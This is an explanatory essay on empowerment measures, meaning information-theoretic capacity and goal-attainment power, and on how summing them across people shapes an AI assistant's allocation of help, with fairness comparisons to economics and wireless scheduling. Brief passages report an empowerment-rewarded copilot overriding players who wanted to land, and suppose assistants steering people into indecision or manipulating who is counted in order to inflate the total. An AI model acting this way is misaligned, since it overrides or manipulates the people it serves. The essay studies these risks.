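# Summing Empowerment Across People as an AI Objective

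## What empowerment measures and what a total of it would be

In AI research, empowerment is the amount of influence that an agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, can have on what happens next through its actions. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the agent can reliably bring about twice as many outcomes. Several research groups have proposed machines that try to raise the empowerment of the people around them, but most of this work concerns one machine and one person. An AI system in a household, a hospital or a government affects many people at once, so its designer needs a way to combine their empowerment. The simplest way is to add up everyone's empowerment with equal weight, which gives summed empowerment.

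### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *Empowerment* because they wanted a single way to score how good a situation is for any kind of agent. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account all give the organism more options. Counting the available actions would capture this only crudely, since some actions lead to the same result and others lead to a different result each time. So they used information theory, the mathematics of communication, and treated the world as a channel. The agent sends a signal by acting, and the later state of the world is the signal received.

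The basic quantity is mutual information: how much an observer who sees only the outcome learns, on average, about the action behind it. If different actions have plainly different results, the observer learns a lot. If the same thing happens whatever the agent does, the observer learns nothing. For actions *a* and later states *s*,

I(A; S) = Σₐ Σₛ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, p(s|a) is the probability that outcome *s* follows, and p(s) is the probability of *s* averaged over all actions. The ratio in brackets compares how likely an outcome is after a particular action with how likely it is in general.

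This number depends on how the agent happens to choose. Empowerment does not, because it is the largest value that any pattern of choice could produce, which information theorists call the channel capacity:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Suppose a person has eight buttons, each of which reliably opens the way to a different room. The most informative pattern is to press each button one time in eight. Each room then has a probability of 1/8 overall and 1 after its own button is pressed. The ratio of the second probability to the first is always 8, and log₂ 8 = 3, so the person has 3 bits of empowerment. If the wires are cut, every ratio becomes 1 and the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Eight more buttons that lead to the same eight rooms would add nothing. Noise can reduce empowerment without eliminating it. A lift that serves two floors and goes to the wrong one a tenth of the time gives its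 passenger about 0.53 bits, while a perfect lift would give 1.

Measuring empowerment requires two modelling choices. The first is the horizon, meaning how many steps ahead to look (Klyubin and colleagues let *a* be a whole sequence of actions and *s* the state after the last of them). The second is what counts as a different outcome. The original definition counts only differences that the agent's own sensors can detect, so a neuron that a patient can unknowingly cause to fire adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Work on assistants usually counts the states in a model of the environment instead, so the result depends on how detailed the model is. If the model records only which of two floors the person is on, and each floor has four of the eight rooms, the same person has 1 bit of empowerment.

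### Effective empowerment

A maximum over hypothetical behaviour is expensive to compute, and it may describe choices that nobody makes. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore drop the maximum and use what they call effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry under the behaviour actually assumed. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, write it for person *i* as

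Eᵢ(s) = I( i's next H actions ; state after H steps | present state s )

with the assistant and everyone else following given rules of behaviour.

The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose the person with eight working buttons goes to the kitchen half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven rooms. Their effective empowerment is about 2.4 bits. If they always go to the kitchen, it is 0, although every button still works, because actions cannot carry more information than their variety allows. Myers and colleagues consider the dependence on real behaviour an advantage because an assistant has only samples of what the person does now, and the measure concentrates on the states that this person tends to seek. The drawback is that an assistant could raise the figure by steering people towards places where they are indecisive.

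An empowerment estimate also depends on how the researchers assume people behave. In the simulations of Yang and colleagues, the simulated people walk planned routes to their goals, but the researchers estimate their empowerment by having everyone move at random.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of getting what one wants. Their alternative, here called goal-attainment power, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, and the person attains it when the world enters one of them. For each goal *g* they define a capability C. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

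C_g(s) = γ · E[ C_g(s′) ]

C is thus the chance of reaching the goal, marked down for delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or 0.729. The chance comes from a model of how people really behave when they pursue a goal, mistakes included. The capabilities then go into one figure:

Power = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

The logarithm makes *k* certain goals worth log₂ *k* bits, so the eight rooms are again worth 3 bits if one leaves delay aside and counts only the outcomes ahead. (The full definition also requires a goal that the present state already satisfies, which keeps the figure from falling below zero.)

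The exponent ζ rewards reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the arithmetic. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, one yielding A or B and the other C or D, they can reach any one of four goals with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Without the exponent, the sum would be 2 in both cases.

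Channel capacity does not distinguish the two cases either. An observer who sees A or B knows that the person picked the first coin, so the capacity is 1 bit, just as it is with two certain outcomes. Yet the person with the coins cannot make any particular outcome more than 50% likely.

Human error widens the gap between channel capacity and goal-attainment power. Suppose a person picks the option they want nine times as often as any single other option. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, again with ζ = 2, a menu of two gives this person 0.70 bits of power and a menu of eight gives 1.34 bits. A menu of 64 gives zero bits, because the person gets what they want only one time in eight. The channel capacities are 1, 3 and 6 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would keep adding options, while one that maximised goal-attainment power would stop at about eight. To calculate goal-attainment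 power, somebody has to supply a model of human behaviour and a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the result, for instance if it splits one kind of goal into many more variants than another.

### Why designers leave people's actual goals out

All three measures appeal to designers because the assistant does not need to find out what anybody wants. The usual alternative is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then help with it. Myers and colleagues point out that people act badly by their own standards, do not always know their goals, and change their minds, and that an assistant pursuing a slightly wrong goal can do real damage.

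Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots that share space with people. The guide has much the same purpose as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to injure a human being, but it does not require the robot to understand a word like "harm". They offered proof-of-principle scenarios and treated the guide as secondary to the robot's job.

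Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, then compared the idea directly with goal inference. In one simulation, blocks hemmed in a person at the centre of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the goal-inferring assistant had to consider every square as a possible goal, the person reached the true one in only 50% of trials. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person stood waiting beside it, giving no further clue. With the empowering assistant, the person reached the goal every time but needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.3 in the trials where inference worked. When the goal-inferring assistant had just two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person also reached the goal every time, in about 2.6 steps. So the case for empowerment is strongest when there are many possible goals or the assistant's list of them is wrong.

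Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a difficult spacecraft-landing game with a computer copilot that could not see the landing site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment, estimated roughly from the spread of positions the craft could drift to. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and hovered instead, because hovering keeps open options that landing uses up.

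Myers and colleagues made the approach work in larger settings, including a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes a noisily rational person, an environment in which every state is reachable, and rewards that are spread evenly over all possible states. The result depends most on the last assumption. Real people care a great deal about a few states and hardly at all about most, so the theorem guarantees much less for them.

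Since 2025 the work has moved beyond the single user. Yang and colleagues study how an assistant built to help one user affects a second person, the bystander, and they report a preliminary trial of an assistant that maximises the two people's total empowerment. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of a whole population, but their formula gives extra bits less weight the more power a person already has. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports large-scale evidence that the assistants can disempower their users, in a looser sense of the word than the one defined here.

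### The sum

The objective itself takes one line. Let the roster be the list of people who count. Then in state *s*

Total(s) = Σ Eᵢ(s), over every person *i* on the roster

Three people with 3 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits of empowerment have a total of 4 bits. An assistant that plans ahead adds up the totals over future steps, usually with a discount, and picks the behaviour with the highest expected result. A designer can replace E with effective empowerment or goal-attainment power, and Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment for their two people. They credit the sum to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). However, that paper's "joint empowerment" is the capacity of everyone's actions taken together, as if the group were a single agent, and it does not generally equal the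 sum of the individual figures.

The sum has the form of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. In both, everyone counts equally, and a loss to one person can be offset by an equal gain to another. But empowerment measures what people can do, not how well they fare. A person in constant pain with eight rooms to choose from contributes 3 bits, while a contented person who has one room and wants no other contributes none. This makes the sum closer to the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a person's position by what they are able to do and be, and which inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure. However, Sen's approach concerns capabilities that people have reason to value, whereas channel capacity is the same 3 bits for eight identical storerooms as for a home, a school, a clinic and five other places worth going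 to, as long as the model represents the storerooms as separate states.

Whether it makes sense to maximise the sum depends on three things, and the first is how concentrated the gains are. Going from eight rooms to sixteen adds one bit of empowerment, and so does going from one room to two. If an assistant can double a capable person's options more easily than those of someone with very few, the total may be highest when most of the help goes to people who need it least.

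Total empowerment also depends on how many people are counted. Twenty people with 1 bit each have a total of 20 bits, which is more than the 15 bits of five people with 3 bits each. An assistant that can influence how many people there are, or who is counted, might therefore raise the total while leaving each person with less control over their life.

The meaning of the sum is also unclear. Suppose two housemates share a lamp, and either can switch it on or off as long as the other leaves it alone. On that assumption, each has 1 bit of empowerment. The sum is 2 bits, enough for four distinct outcomes, but the lamp can only be on or off.

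## Choosing what to add: options or bits

For one person, it makes little difference whether a designer records eight options as 8 or as 3 bits. Whatever raises one figure raises the other, so an assistant with a single user would make the same choices under both, at least when it can be certain of the results. The choice of unit becomes important when the designer adds up several people's figures.

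Suppose a group of 1,001 people has two possible futures. In the concentrated future, one person has 20 bits of empowerment, or 1,048,576 options, and everyone else has a single option, which is 0 bits. In the shared future, that one person has a single option and the other 1,000 people have 10 bits each, or 1,024 options. A designer who adds options will favour the concentrated future, which has 1,049,576 in total compared with 1,024,001 in the shared future. A designer who adds bits will favour the shared future, which has 10,000 bits compared with 20. Both designers could truthfully say that they are maximising the sum of everyone's empowerment.

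### Adding bits means multiplying options

If Nᵢ is person *i*'s option count, their empowerment is log₂ Nᵢ, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

Σ log₂ Nᵢ = log₂ ( N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ )

For a fixed group of people, the future with the most total bits is the one with the largest product of option counts. For example, two people with 8 and 4 options have 3 + 2 = 5 bits, and 8 × 4 = 32 = 2⁵. If neither interferes with the other, they can bring about 32 combined arrangements.

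Bargaining theory uses the same kind of product. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two people choosing among possible deals should pick the one with the largest product of their gains over having no deal, which economists call the Nash product. One advantage is that nobody has to decide how the two people's scales compare, because doubling all of one person's figures doubles every product and leaves the best deal unchanged. Summed bits have this property too. If a model of the world splits each of one person's outcomes into two, that person gains one bit in every future and the ranking of futures stays the same. If the designer sums options instead of bits, that person's weight in the total doubles.

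In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision* (1987), the philosopher Patrick Suppes reached the product by analogy with physics, where quantities of the same kind add and quantities of different kinds multiply, as mass and acceleration do. He suggested treating each person's freedom as a separate kind of quantity and multiplying the amounts, each raised to its own power. If the powers are equal, the rule has Nash's form and gives everyone's bits equal weight. Suppes offered this only as an idea worth examining. The analogy is a weak reason to distribute freedom in a particular way, and it seems a better argument that the product's rankings don't depend on the scale used to measure each person's freedom.

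Nash's rule multiplies gains, so a deal that gives one side nothing scores zero. Summing bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of options, and a person with no choice still has one option, which leaves the product unchanged. Suppose two people could have 8 options each, or one could have 64 and the other 1. Both arrangements total 6 bits, so an assistant maximising summed empowerment would be indifferent between them. Under Nash's rule, with a single option as the starting point, the equal arrangement would score 7 × 7 = 49 and the unequal one 63 × 0 = 0.

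### Limiting what one person can contribute

Heitzig and Potham want an assistant to prefer the equal arrangement. Their inequality-averse aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iᵢ)

where Iᵢ is person *i*'s power in bits and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the aggregate counts against inequality. They derive the formula from a list of axioms and use goal-attainment power for I, but the arithmetic works for any figure in bits.

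The formula is easier to read in options, because with ξ = 1 the term 2^(−I) is 1/N for a person with N options. The assistant tries to keep the sum of these fractions small. Someone with one option adds 1 to the sum, someone with two adds 1/2, and someone with 1,024 adds about 1/1,000. A person's fraction can't fall below zero, so going from one option to two lowers the sum as much as going from two to infinitely many. For the two people above, P is 2 bits when each has 8 options and about −0.02 when one has 64 and the other has 1. For the group of 1,001, P is about −1 in the shared future and −10 in the concentrated one.

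This ceiling partly protects a person's last bit, the step from two options to one. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham recommend ξ = 1 because no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can then make up for the loss of somebody's last bit. Their later paper gives the general rule that gains to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can never make up for the loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1.

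With ξ = 1, the protection holds against the gains of only one other person who starts with two options, so it is weaker than it sounds. If two such people each go from two options to five, the aggregate rises even though a third person has lost all choice. Protecting against the gains of a thousand such people would take a ξ of about 10. The protection is much stronger when the other people are already well off. At ξ = 1, even 512 people with 1,024 options each could not make up for the loss, however many more options they gained. Under summed bits, one of them could offset it by going from 1,024 options to 2,048.

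The three objectives belong to one family. Heitzig and Potham point out that their formula, written in terms of options, has what welfare economists call constant relative inequality aversion, meaning that the value of one more option falls as a fixed power of the number a person already has. For somebody with N options, that value is proportional to 1/N^(1+ξ). Setting ξ to −1 makes every option worth the same, which is equivalent to adding options. As ξ approaches 0, the value approaches 1/N, which is equivalent to adding bits. Summed empowerment adds bits, so it has some aversion to inequality in options but none to inequality in bits.

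### What one lost option costs

Suppose a person has *k* options, where *k* is large, and loses one. The table shows how many whole options someone else must gain to keep the aggregate from falling.

| What the designer adds | Contribution of a person with N options | Gain needed by someone with k options | With 2k | With 10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | N | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits | log₂ N | 2 | 3 | 11 |
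| Bounded form, ξ = 1 | −1/N | 2 | 5 | 101 |

Heitzig and Potham give the 2 and the 5 in the last row, and the other figures follow by the same reasoning. For bits, if the person with 2*k* options gains *m*, the product of the two option counts must not fall:

(k − 1)(2k + m) ≥ k · 2k, so m ≥ 2k / (k − 1)

The right-hand side is slightly more than 2, which makes 3 the smallest whole number that will do. With *k* = 100, for example, 99 × 202 = 19,998 falls just short of the original 20,000, while 99 × 203 = 20,097 exceeds it. For the bounded form, the sum of the two fractions must not rise:

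1/(k − 1) + 1/(2k + m) ≤ 1/k + 1/(2k), so m ≥ 4k / (k − 3)

This is slightly more than 4, so the answer is 5.

The rules differ more as inequality grows, and the difference increases quickly. If the second person has 1,024 times as many options as the first, the compensation for one lost option is still 1 when the designer adds options, but roughly a thousand when the designer adds bits and roughly a million under the bounded form.

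An assistant that could double any one person's options would therefore pick the person with the most options if it maximized the sum of options, and the person with the fewest if it maximized the bounded form. If it maximized the sum of bits, it would have no preference. Real help rarely multiplies everyone's options by the same factor, so the choice under summed bits depends on how many bits each person gains from a given amount of help, which is the returns curve.

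### Counting and logarithms in the economics of freedom

Economists have studied how much freedom a menu of options gives, and the best-known result favours counting the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms. The first is that any two menus with only one option offer equal freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more. The only ranking that satisfies all three is what they call "the naive principle of simply counting". By the first axiom, a menu with only a train ride ranks equal to a menu with only a car ride, and by the third, adding a bicycle to each keeps them equal. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size rank equal, and the second axiom places larger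 menus above smaller ones.

The theorem only ranks menus, so it does not support adding options rather than bits. Eight options outrank four whether they are counted directly, as 8 and 4, or in bits, as 3 and 2. To choose between the scales, a designer has to say what ought to add up.

Option counts add when two menus with nothing in common merge into one, a property Suppes made an axiom in 1987, while bits add when a person makes two independent decisions. Somebody who picks one of eight dinners and one of four films has 32 possible evenings, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Adding the option counts gives 12, which has no particular meaning here. Heitzig and Potham require additivity across independent decisions, which is why their individual measure has a logarithm. This seems the more useful property for an assistant that affects many parts of a person's life, but additivity within one life does not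 show that a bit is worth the same to everybody.

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, later moved to a logarithmic measure himself. He proposed to measure freedom by the entropy of the choices people actually make:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of people, or of occasions, for each option. With *n* equally popular options this is log₂ *n*. Among the American presidential elections for which he had the popular vote, those of 1860 and 1912 score highest, at 1.87 bits, and that of 1964 scores lowest, at 0.98. When people always get what they choose, Suppes's entropy is the same quantity as effective empowerment, and it has the same weakness. An honest election that ends 90% to 10% scores only 0.47 bits, however free the campaign. Suppes saw some merit in this objection, but thought that a study of the campaign would usually agree with the result, which is much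 easier to measure.

*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) comes closest to giving an argument for adding bits across people. In its model, a planner must choose between institutions, knowing how people will behave in them but not what they want. If the planner's preferences satisfy six axioms, the planner must rank institutions by a sum over people. Each person's term is the average value the planner places on that person's outcomes, plus a weight times the mutual information between the person's strategies and those outcomes. If the planner considers all outcomes equally good and gives everyone the same positive weight, the planner ranks institutions by summed effective empowerment.

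Rommeswinkel's example of the segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s shows why the measure should include behaviour. The law did not oblige any passenger to give up a seat to another, so a count of legal options would include staying seated among black passengers' choices. But the police arrested those who stayed seated, and almost all black passengers stood up. Their behaviour therefore carried almost no information about where they ended up, so the measure puts their freedom close to zero.

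The theorem does not settle the matter, because the planner may give different people different weights, and equal weights are a further assumption. One of the axioms also rules out aversion to inequality in bits. It requires that improving one part of an interaction always improves the whole, provided that part's outcomes occur nowhere else. Suppose a planner can give either of two people one more choice at work and, considering work alone, is indifferent between them. Under the axiom, the planner cannot then favour the person with fewer choices at home. Anyone who finds that preference reasonable has a reason to reject the axiom. Heitzig and Potham accept aversion to inequality instead. Their aggregate adds up across independent parts of life for one person, but they show that this cannot hold for several people if the aggregate is averse to inequality.

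### Near-identical options

Whichever scale the designer picks, someone has to decide what counts as a separate option. The usual objection to Pattanaik and Xu's theorem concerns their third axiom. A traveller who can only take a train and a traveller who can only take a blue bus are equally unfree. If both can now take a red bus too, they remain equally free under the axiom, although the first can choose between a train and a bus and the second can only choose the colour of the bus.

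In 1994 the economist Ken Binmore put a similar puzzle to Suppes, about an election between two candidates with the same politics. Suppes answered by calculating the entropy over types of candidate. If voters care about *m* yes-or-no properties, there are 2^*m* possible types. Two candidates of the same type then give 0 bits, and with three relevant properties no election can exceed 3 bits, however many people stand. Suppes also sketched a weighted version, since a candidate's views on foreign policy matter more to most voters than views on the national parks budget.

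The same remedy would work for an assistant's model of the world, but empowerment was meant to avoid the need for someone to list the properties that matter, and this remedy requires such a list. Rommeswinkel accepts this requirement and treats deciding which outcomes are relevantly different as a moral judgement that the planner must make.

The damage from duplicate options depends on the scale. Suppose a person can choose among 1,024 dinners and an assistant offers each one with a choice of ten barely different garnishes. If the designer adds options, this is worth 9,216, as much as giving a second option to 9,216 people who had only one. If the designer adds bits, it is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3, still more than giving a second option to three such people. Under the bounded form with ξ = 1, the assistant would have to do the same for about 570 diners to match a second option for one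 person. Taking logarithms greatly reduces the problem, but an assistant could still find it easier to multiply garnishes than to help somebody who has no choice.

The public seem less troubled by near-identical options than theorists are. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the hospitals open to two imaginary patients. 73% of respondents said that a menu of two hospitals offered more freedom when it gained a third almost identical to the others, and 75% said so when the third was clearly different. Overall, rules based mainly on the number of options best fitted the answers of 68% of respondents.

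However, the same people gave the number of hospitals much less weight when asked which patient had the better insurance plan. Only 25% thought adding a very bad hospital improved a plan, although 55% thought it increased freedom. In another comparison, 73% saw more freedom in three middling hospitals than in one better hospital, but 55% preferred the plan with the single hospital. These results are awkward for any objective based only on empowerment, whichever scale it uses. The survey does not show which scale is best, because respondents judged only which menu offered more, and menus of one, two and three hospitals rank in the same order whether measured in options or bits.

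## Testing whether the total favours people who are already capable

An assistant that maximises summed empowerment gives each hour of help to whoever gains the most bits from it, so it helps someone with 20 bits who would gain 1 more before someone with none who would gain 0.9. A simple way to test whether this favours capable people is to divide a fixed amount of help between two people in every possible way and see which division gives the largest total.

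### Marginal bits decide the split

Let f(x) be the bits a person has after receiving *x* hours of help, which is their returns curve. The slope of the curve is their marginal bits, the amount that a little more help would add. With *B* hours to divide, the assistant looks for the *x* that maximises

Total = f₁(x) + f₂(B − x)

Whenever one person's marginal bits are higher than the other's, moving some help to that person raises the total. The assistant keeps moving help until their marginal bits are equal or one person has all the help.

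If both people have the same curve, only its shape matters. The table divides ten hours between two such people.

| Shape of the curve | Bits after x hours | Total if each gets 5 hours | Total if one gets all 10 | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (each hour adds less) | log₂(1 + x) | 5.2 | 3.5 | Equal |
| Linear (each hour adds the same) | x/2 | 5 | 5 | Any |
| Convex (each hour adds more) | x²/10 | 5 | 10 | Everything to one person |

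With the concave curve, each hour of help gives a person one new option. A new option adds fewer bits for someone who already has many, so maximising the total spreads the help out. With the linear curve, every two hours of help double a person's options, however many they have, so the total is the same however the help is divided. With the convex curve, each doubling takes less help than the one before.

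Convex returns are common, because a lot of help is useless until it is complete. If a licence requires a ten-session course, splitting ten sessions evenly between two people leaves both without one. Most people would accept giving all ten to one person. But if the licence makes the next course just as valuable to its holder as to the other person, maximising the total gives no reason to take turns.

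The allocation is most sensitive to small differences between people when returns are linear. If one person gains 0.6 bits an hour and the other 0.5, the total is highest when the first person gets all ten hours, which yields 6 bits instead of the 5.5 from an equal split. The first person still gets all ten hours if the rates are 0.501 and 0.500, although this raises the total by only 0.005 bits and the second person loses 2.5. An assistant can only estimate these rates, so a small measurement error could decide who gets all the hours.

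Heitzig and Potham think linear returns are plausible for money, since a person can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. If each payment settles one yes-or-no question, it adds one bit of empowerment. When dividing a resource between two people under their inequality-averse aggregate, the assistant prefers an equal split if returns are concave, linear or mildly convex. It concentrates the resource only if returns are strongly convex.

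The plain sum leads to unequal splits at much lower convexity than the aggregate does. With four units to divide and a curve of f(m) = m², an assistant maximising the sum would give one person 16 bits and the other none, while one maximising the aggregate (with ξ = 1) would give them 4 bits each. But the aggregate does not always prevent concentration. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham show that with one unit and the same curve, the assistant gives it all to one person, who then has 1 bit, when an equal split would have given each a quarter of a bit. With the curve m² + 0.1 log m, which heavily penalises leaving anyone with nothing, one person gets about 14% of the resource, compared with about 5% under the plain sum.

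Heitzig and Potham also built a more detailed model of money. The world has yes-or-no features, each controlled by somebody who tosses a coin unless paid one unit to settle it a particular way. A goal specifies some of these features. A person who can pay for all of them is certain to attain the goal, and each unit they are short halves the chance. They find that the aggregate leads to an equal split of money here too, even if more specific goals, or less specific ones, count for more.

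In a small version of this model, the plain sum gives the same answer. With four features, a person's first unit adds 2 bits, the second 0.94, the third 0.37 and the fourth 0.07. Giving two people two units each produces a total of 6.9 bits, against 4.4 if one person has all four. The same example about money therefore implies indifference in the simple version and an equal split in the detailed one. A designer who wants to know how an assistant would distribute help has to look at the returns curves in its model as well as the objective.

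### Ana, Ben and water-filling

Information theory has a standard returns curve for someone whose actions compete with chance:

Bits = ½ log₂(1 + budget / noise)

This is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, which adds random noise with a bell-shaped distribution to whatever the sender transmits. The budget stands for how strongly a person can act on the world, and the noise stands for everything that makes the results unpredictable, such as unreliable tools, poor health or an irregular bus service. Suppose Ana's noise is 1 and Ben's is 4, so that Ben needs four units of help to get what Ana gets from one.

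The slope of the curve is about 0.72 / (noise + budget so far). The first small amount of help therefore adds bits at a rate of 0.72 per unit for Ana and 0.18 for Ben. Ana's rate falls as she receives more, and it equals Ben's after three units, when her noise of 1 plus her budget of 3 matches his noise of 4. Until then, every unit goes to Ana. With a total budget of 2, she gets all of it and has 0.79 bits, while Ben has none.

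Beyond three units, the assistant has to keep the two rates equal, so each person's noise plus their share of the budget must be the same. With a budget of 11, the two noises and the budget add up to 16, so each person's noise and share must add up to 8. Ana gets 7 units and Ben gets 4.

Engineers call this rule water-filling. Tse and Viswanath (2005), in *Fundamentals of Wireless Communication*, describe pouring the available power like water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The height of the floor under each channel represents that channel's noise, and the depth of the water above it is the channel's share of the power. A channel gets no power if its floor is higher than the water's surface.

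| Budget | Ana's share | Ben's share | Ana's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 59 | 31 | 28 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 251 | 127 | 124 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Once the budget reaches 3, Ana gets three units more than Ben, so their shares converge as it grows. But she stays exactly 1 bit ahead, with twice as many options. The gap in bits is half the logarithm of the ratio between their noises, so if Ben's noise were a hundred times Ana's, she would stay 3.3 bits ahead, with ten times as many options.

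Some of this inequality adds very little to the total. With a budget of 11, an equal split of 5.5 units each would give Ana 1.35 bits and Ben 0.62. Compared with that split, water-filling raises the total by less than 0.03 bits and reduces Ben's empowerment by a fifth. Making the two equally empowered would lower the total much more, from 2 bits to 1.68. Ben would need 8.8 of the 11 units, and each person would have 0.84 bits.

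If Ana starts with 6 units of her own and Ben still starts with nothing, her floor is at 7 and his is at 4, so the next three units all go to him. Her lead shrinks from 1.4 bits to 1. "Capable" can therefore mean already having a lot, which counts against a person when the assistant distributes more help, or making good use of help, which counts in their favour. The sum leads the assistant towards the same 1-bit gap whether Ana starts level with Ben or more than 1 bit ahead.

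The calculations above add to what people can do, but an assistant might instead make the results of their actions more predictable. Take two identical people with a budget of 4 and a noise of 4, who have 0.5 bits each, and an assistant that can remove three units of noise. If it removes 1.5 from each, the total is 1.38 bits. If it removes all three from one person, the total is 1.66 bits. The returns from removing noise are convex, since a channel's capacity grows without limit as its noise approaches zero. An assistant maximising the total would therefore concentrate this kind of help even among identical people, and would first help those whose lives are already predictable. This assumes that every unit of noise is equally hard to remove. In practice the last errors are usually the hardest to remove, which would reduce the concentration and might reverse it.

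### Total data rate in wireless networks

Giving no power to a weak channel is acceptable when the channel is just a slice of the radio spectrum, but it is a problem when the channel belongs to a person. Wireless engineers ran into this problem because a phone network's total data rate is a sum of bits over its users.

Their version is harsher than Ana and Ben's because phones in one cell share the same frequencies. Tse and Viswanath warn against applying water-filling across users as though each brought a new channel. At any moment, the strengths of all the users' signals add up inside a single logarithm, so a unit of power raises the total most when it goes to the user with the strongest connection. If Ana and Ben shared one channel, Ana would get all the power at any budget. Knopp and Humblet (1995), in *Information capacity and power control in single-cell multiuser communications*, reached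 this result for phones sending to a base station. Only one user transmits at a time, over the whole band, and users get more power when their connections are good.

This can be fair over time if everyone's connection fluctuates in the same way, because each person's is then sometimes the strongest. Taking turns like this even raises each user's average rate. But *Hard Fairness Versus Proportional Fairness in Wireless Communications* (2008) points out that serving only the best connection can be very unfair when users are at different distances from the mast, because those differences change much more slowly than connections fluctuate.

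In other cases, a fair division and an unfair one give the same total. Tse and Viswanath give an example of two phones with fixed power, one of which reaches the base station a hundred times as strongly as the other. Together the phones can send at most about 6.7 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. The weak phone gets 1 of those bits if the receiver decodes the strong phone first and subtracts its signal, but only 0.014 if the receiver decodes the weak phone first. Both orders maximise the total, so an engineer who cared only about the total would have no reason to choose the one that gives the weak phone seventy times as much.

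The engineers' usual remedy is proportional fairness. Princeton University's lecture slides *TCP Congestion Control* define an allocation as proportionally fair if no switch to another feasible allocation would make the sum of everyone's percentage changes positive. Moving two users from rates of 10 and 1 to rates of 9 and 1.5 cuts the first user's rate by 10% and raises the second's by 50%, so it is an improvement by this measure, even though the total falls by half a unit. Finding a proportionally fair allocation is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rates. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that networks can reach such an allocation if each sender follows simple rules for raising or lowering its own rate. An earlier paper by Kelly, summarised in ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, weighted users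 by how much they chose to pay, which would favour people with more money.

In a third-generation mobile data standard, the base station follows a similar rule every 1.67 milliseconds. It divides the rate each user could get now by that user's recent average rate, and serves the user with the highest ratio. Someone with a poor connection who could get 150 units now and averages 100 is served before someone with a good connection who could get 900 and averages 1,000. Each user is served when their connection is near its own best, even if others have faster connections.

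Summed empowerment is proportionally fair in option counts, because a sum of bits is a sum of their logarithms. But the engineers started from bits and found their sum unfair, so they took the logarithm of each number of bits before adding. Doing the same for Ana and Ben with a budget of 11 would give Ana about 4.7 units (1.26 bits) and Ben 6.3 (0.68 bits). The total number of bits would be only 3% lower than under water-filling.

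Fairness can reduce the total much more when people differ more. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) reports a simulation with ten ordinary users and a growing number of weak ones, whose average connections were a hundred times worse. Proportional fairness reduced the total data rate by almost 10% with one weak user and by 40% with ten. The paper proposed limiting this loss by excluding some of the weak users from service. An AI designer facing a similar loss might be tempted to do the same, but leaving people out of the calculation would hide the loss without removing it.

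### Poor converters and utility monsters

Economists and philosophers raised the same difficulty about adding up welfare. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone very good at turning income into pleasure. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give the disabled person less, adding a lower income to the disadvantage of getting less utility from it.

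Maximising total empowerment can direct more help to the person who is already better at using it. Suppose Ana has log₂(1 + *x*) bits of empowerment after *x* hours of help, and Ben has half as many after the same amount. Splitting ten hours equally gives Ana 2.6 bits and Ben 1.3. But the total is highest when Ana gets seven hours and Ben gets three, which gives her 3 bits and him 1. Ben then has a third of Ana's empowerment, rather than the half he would have under an equal split.

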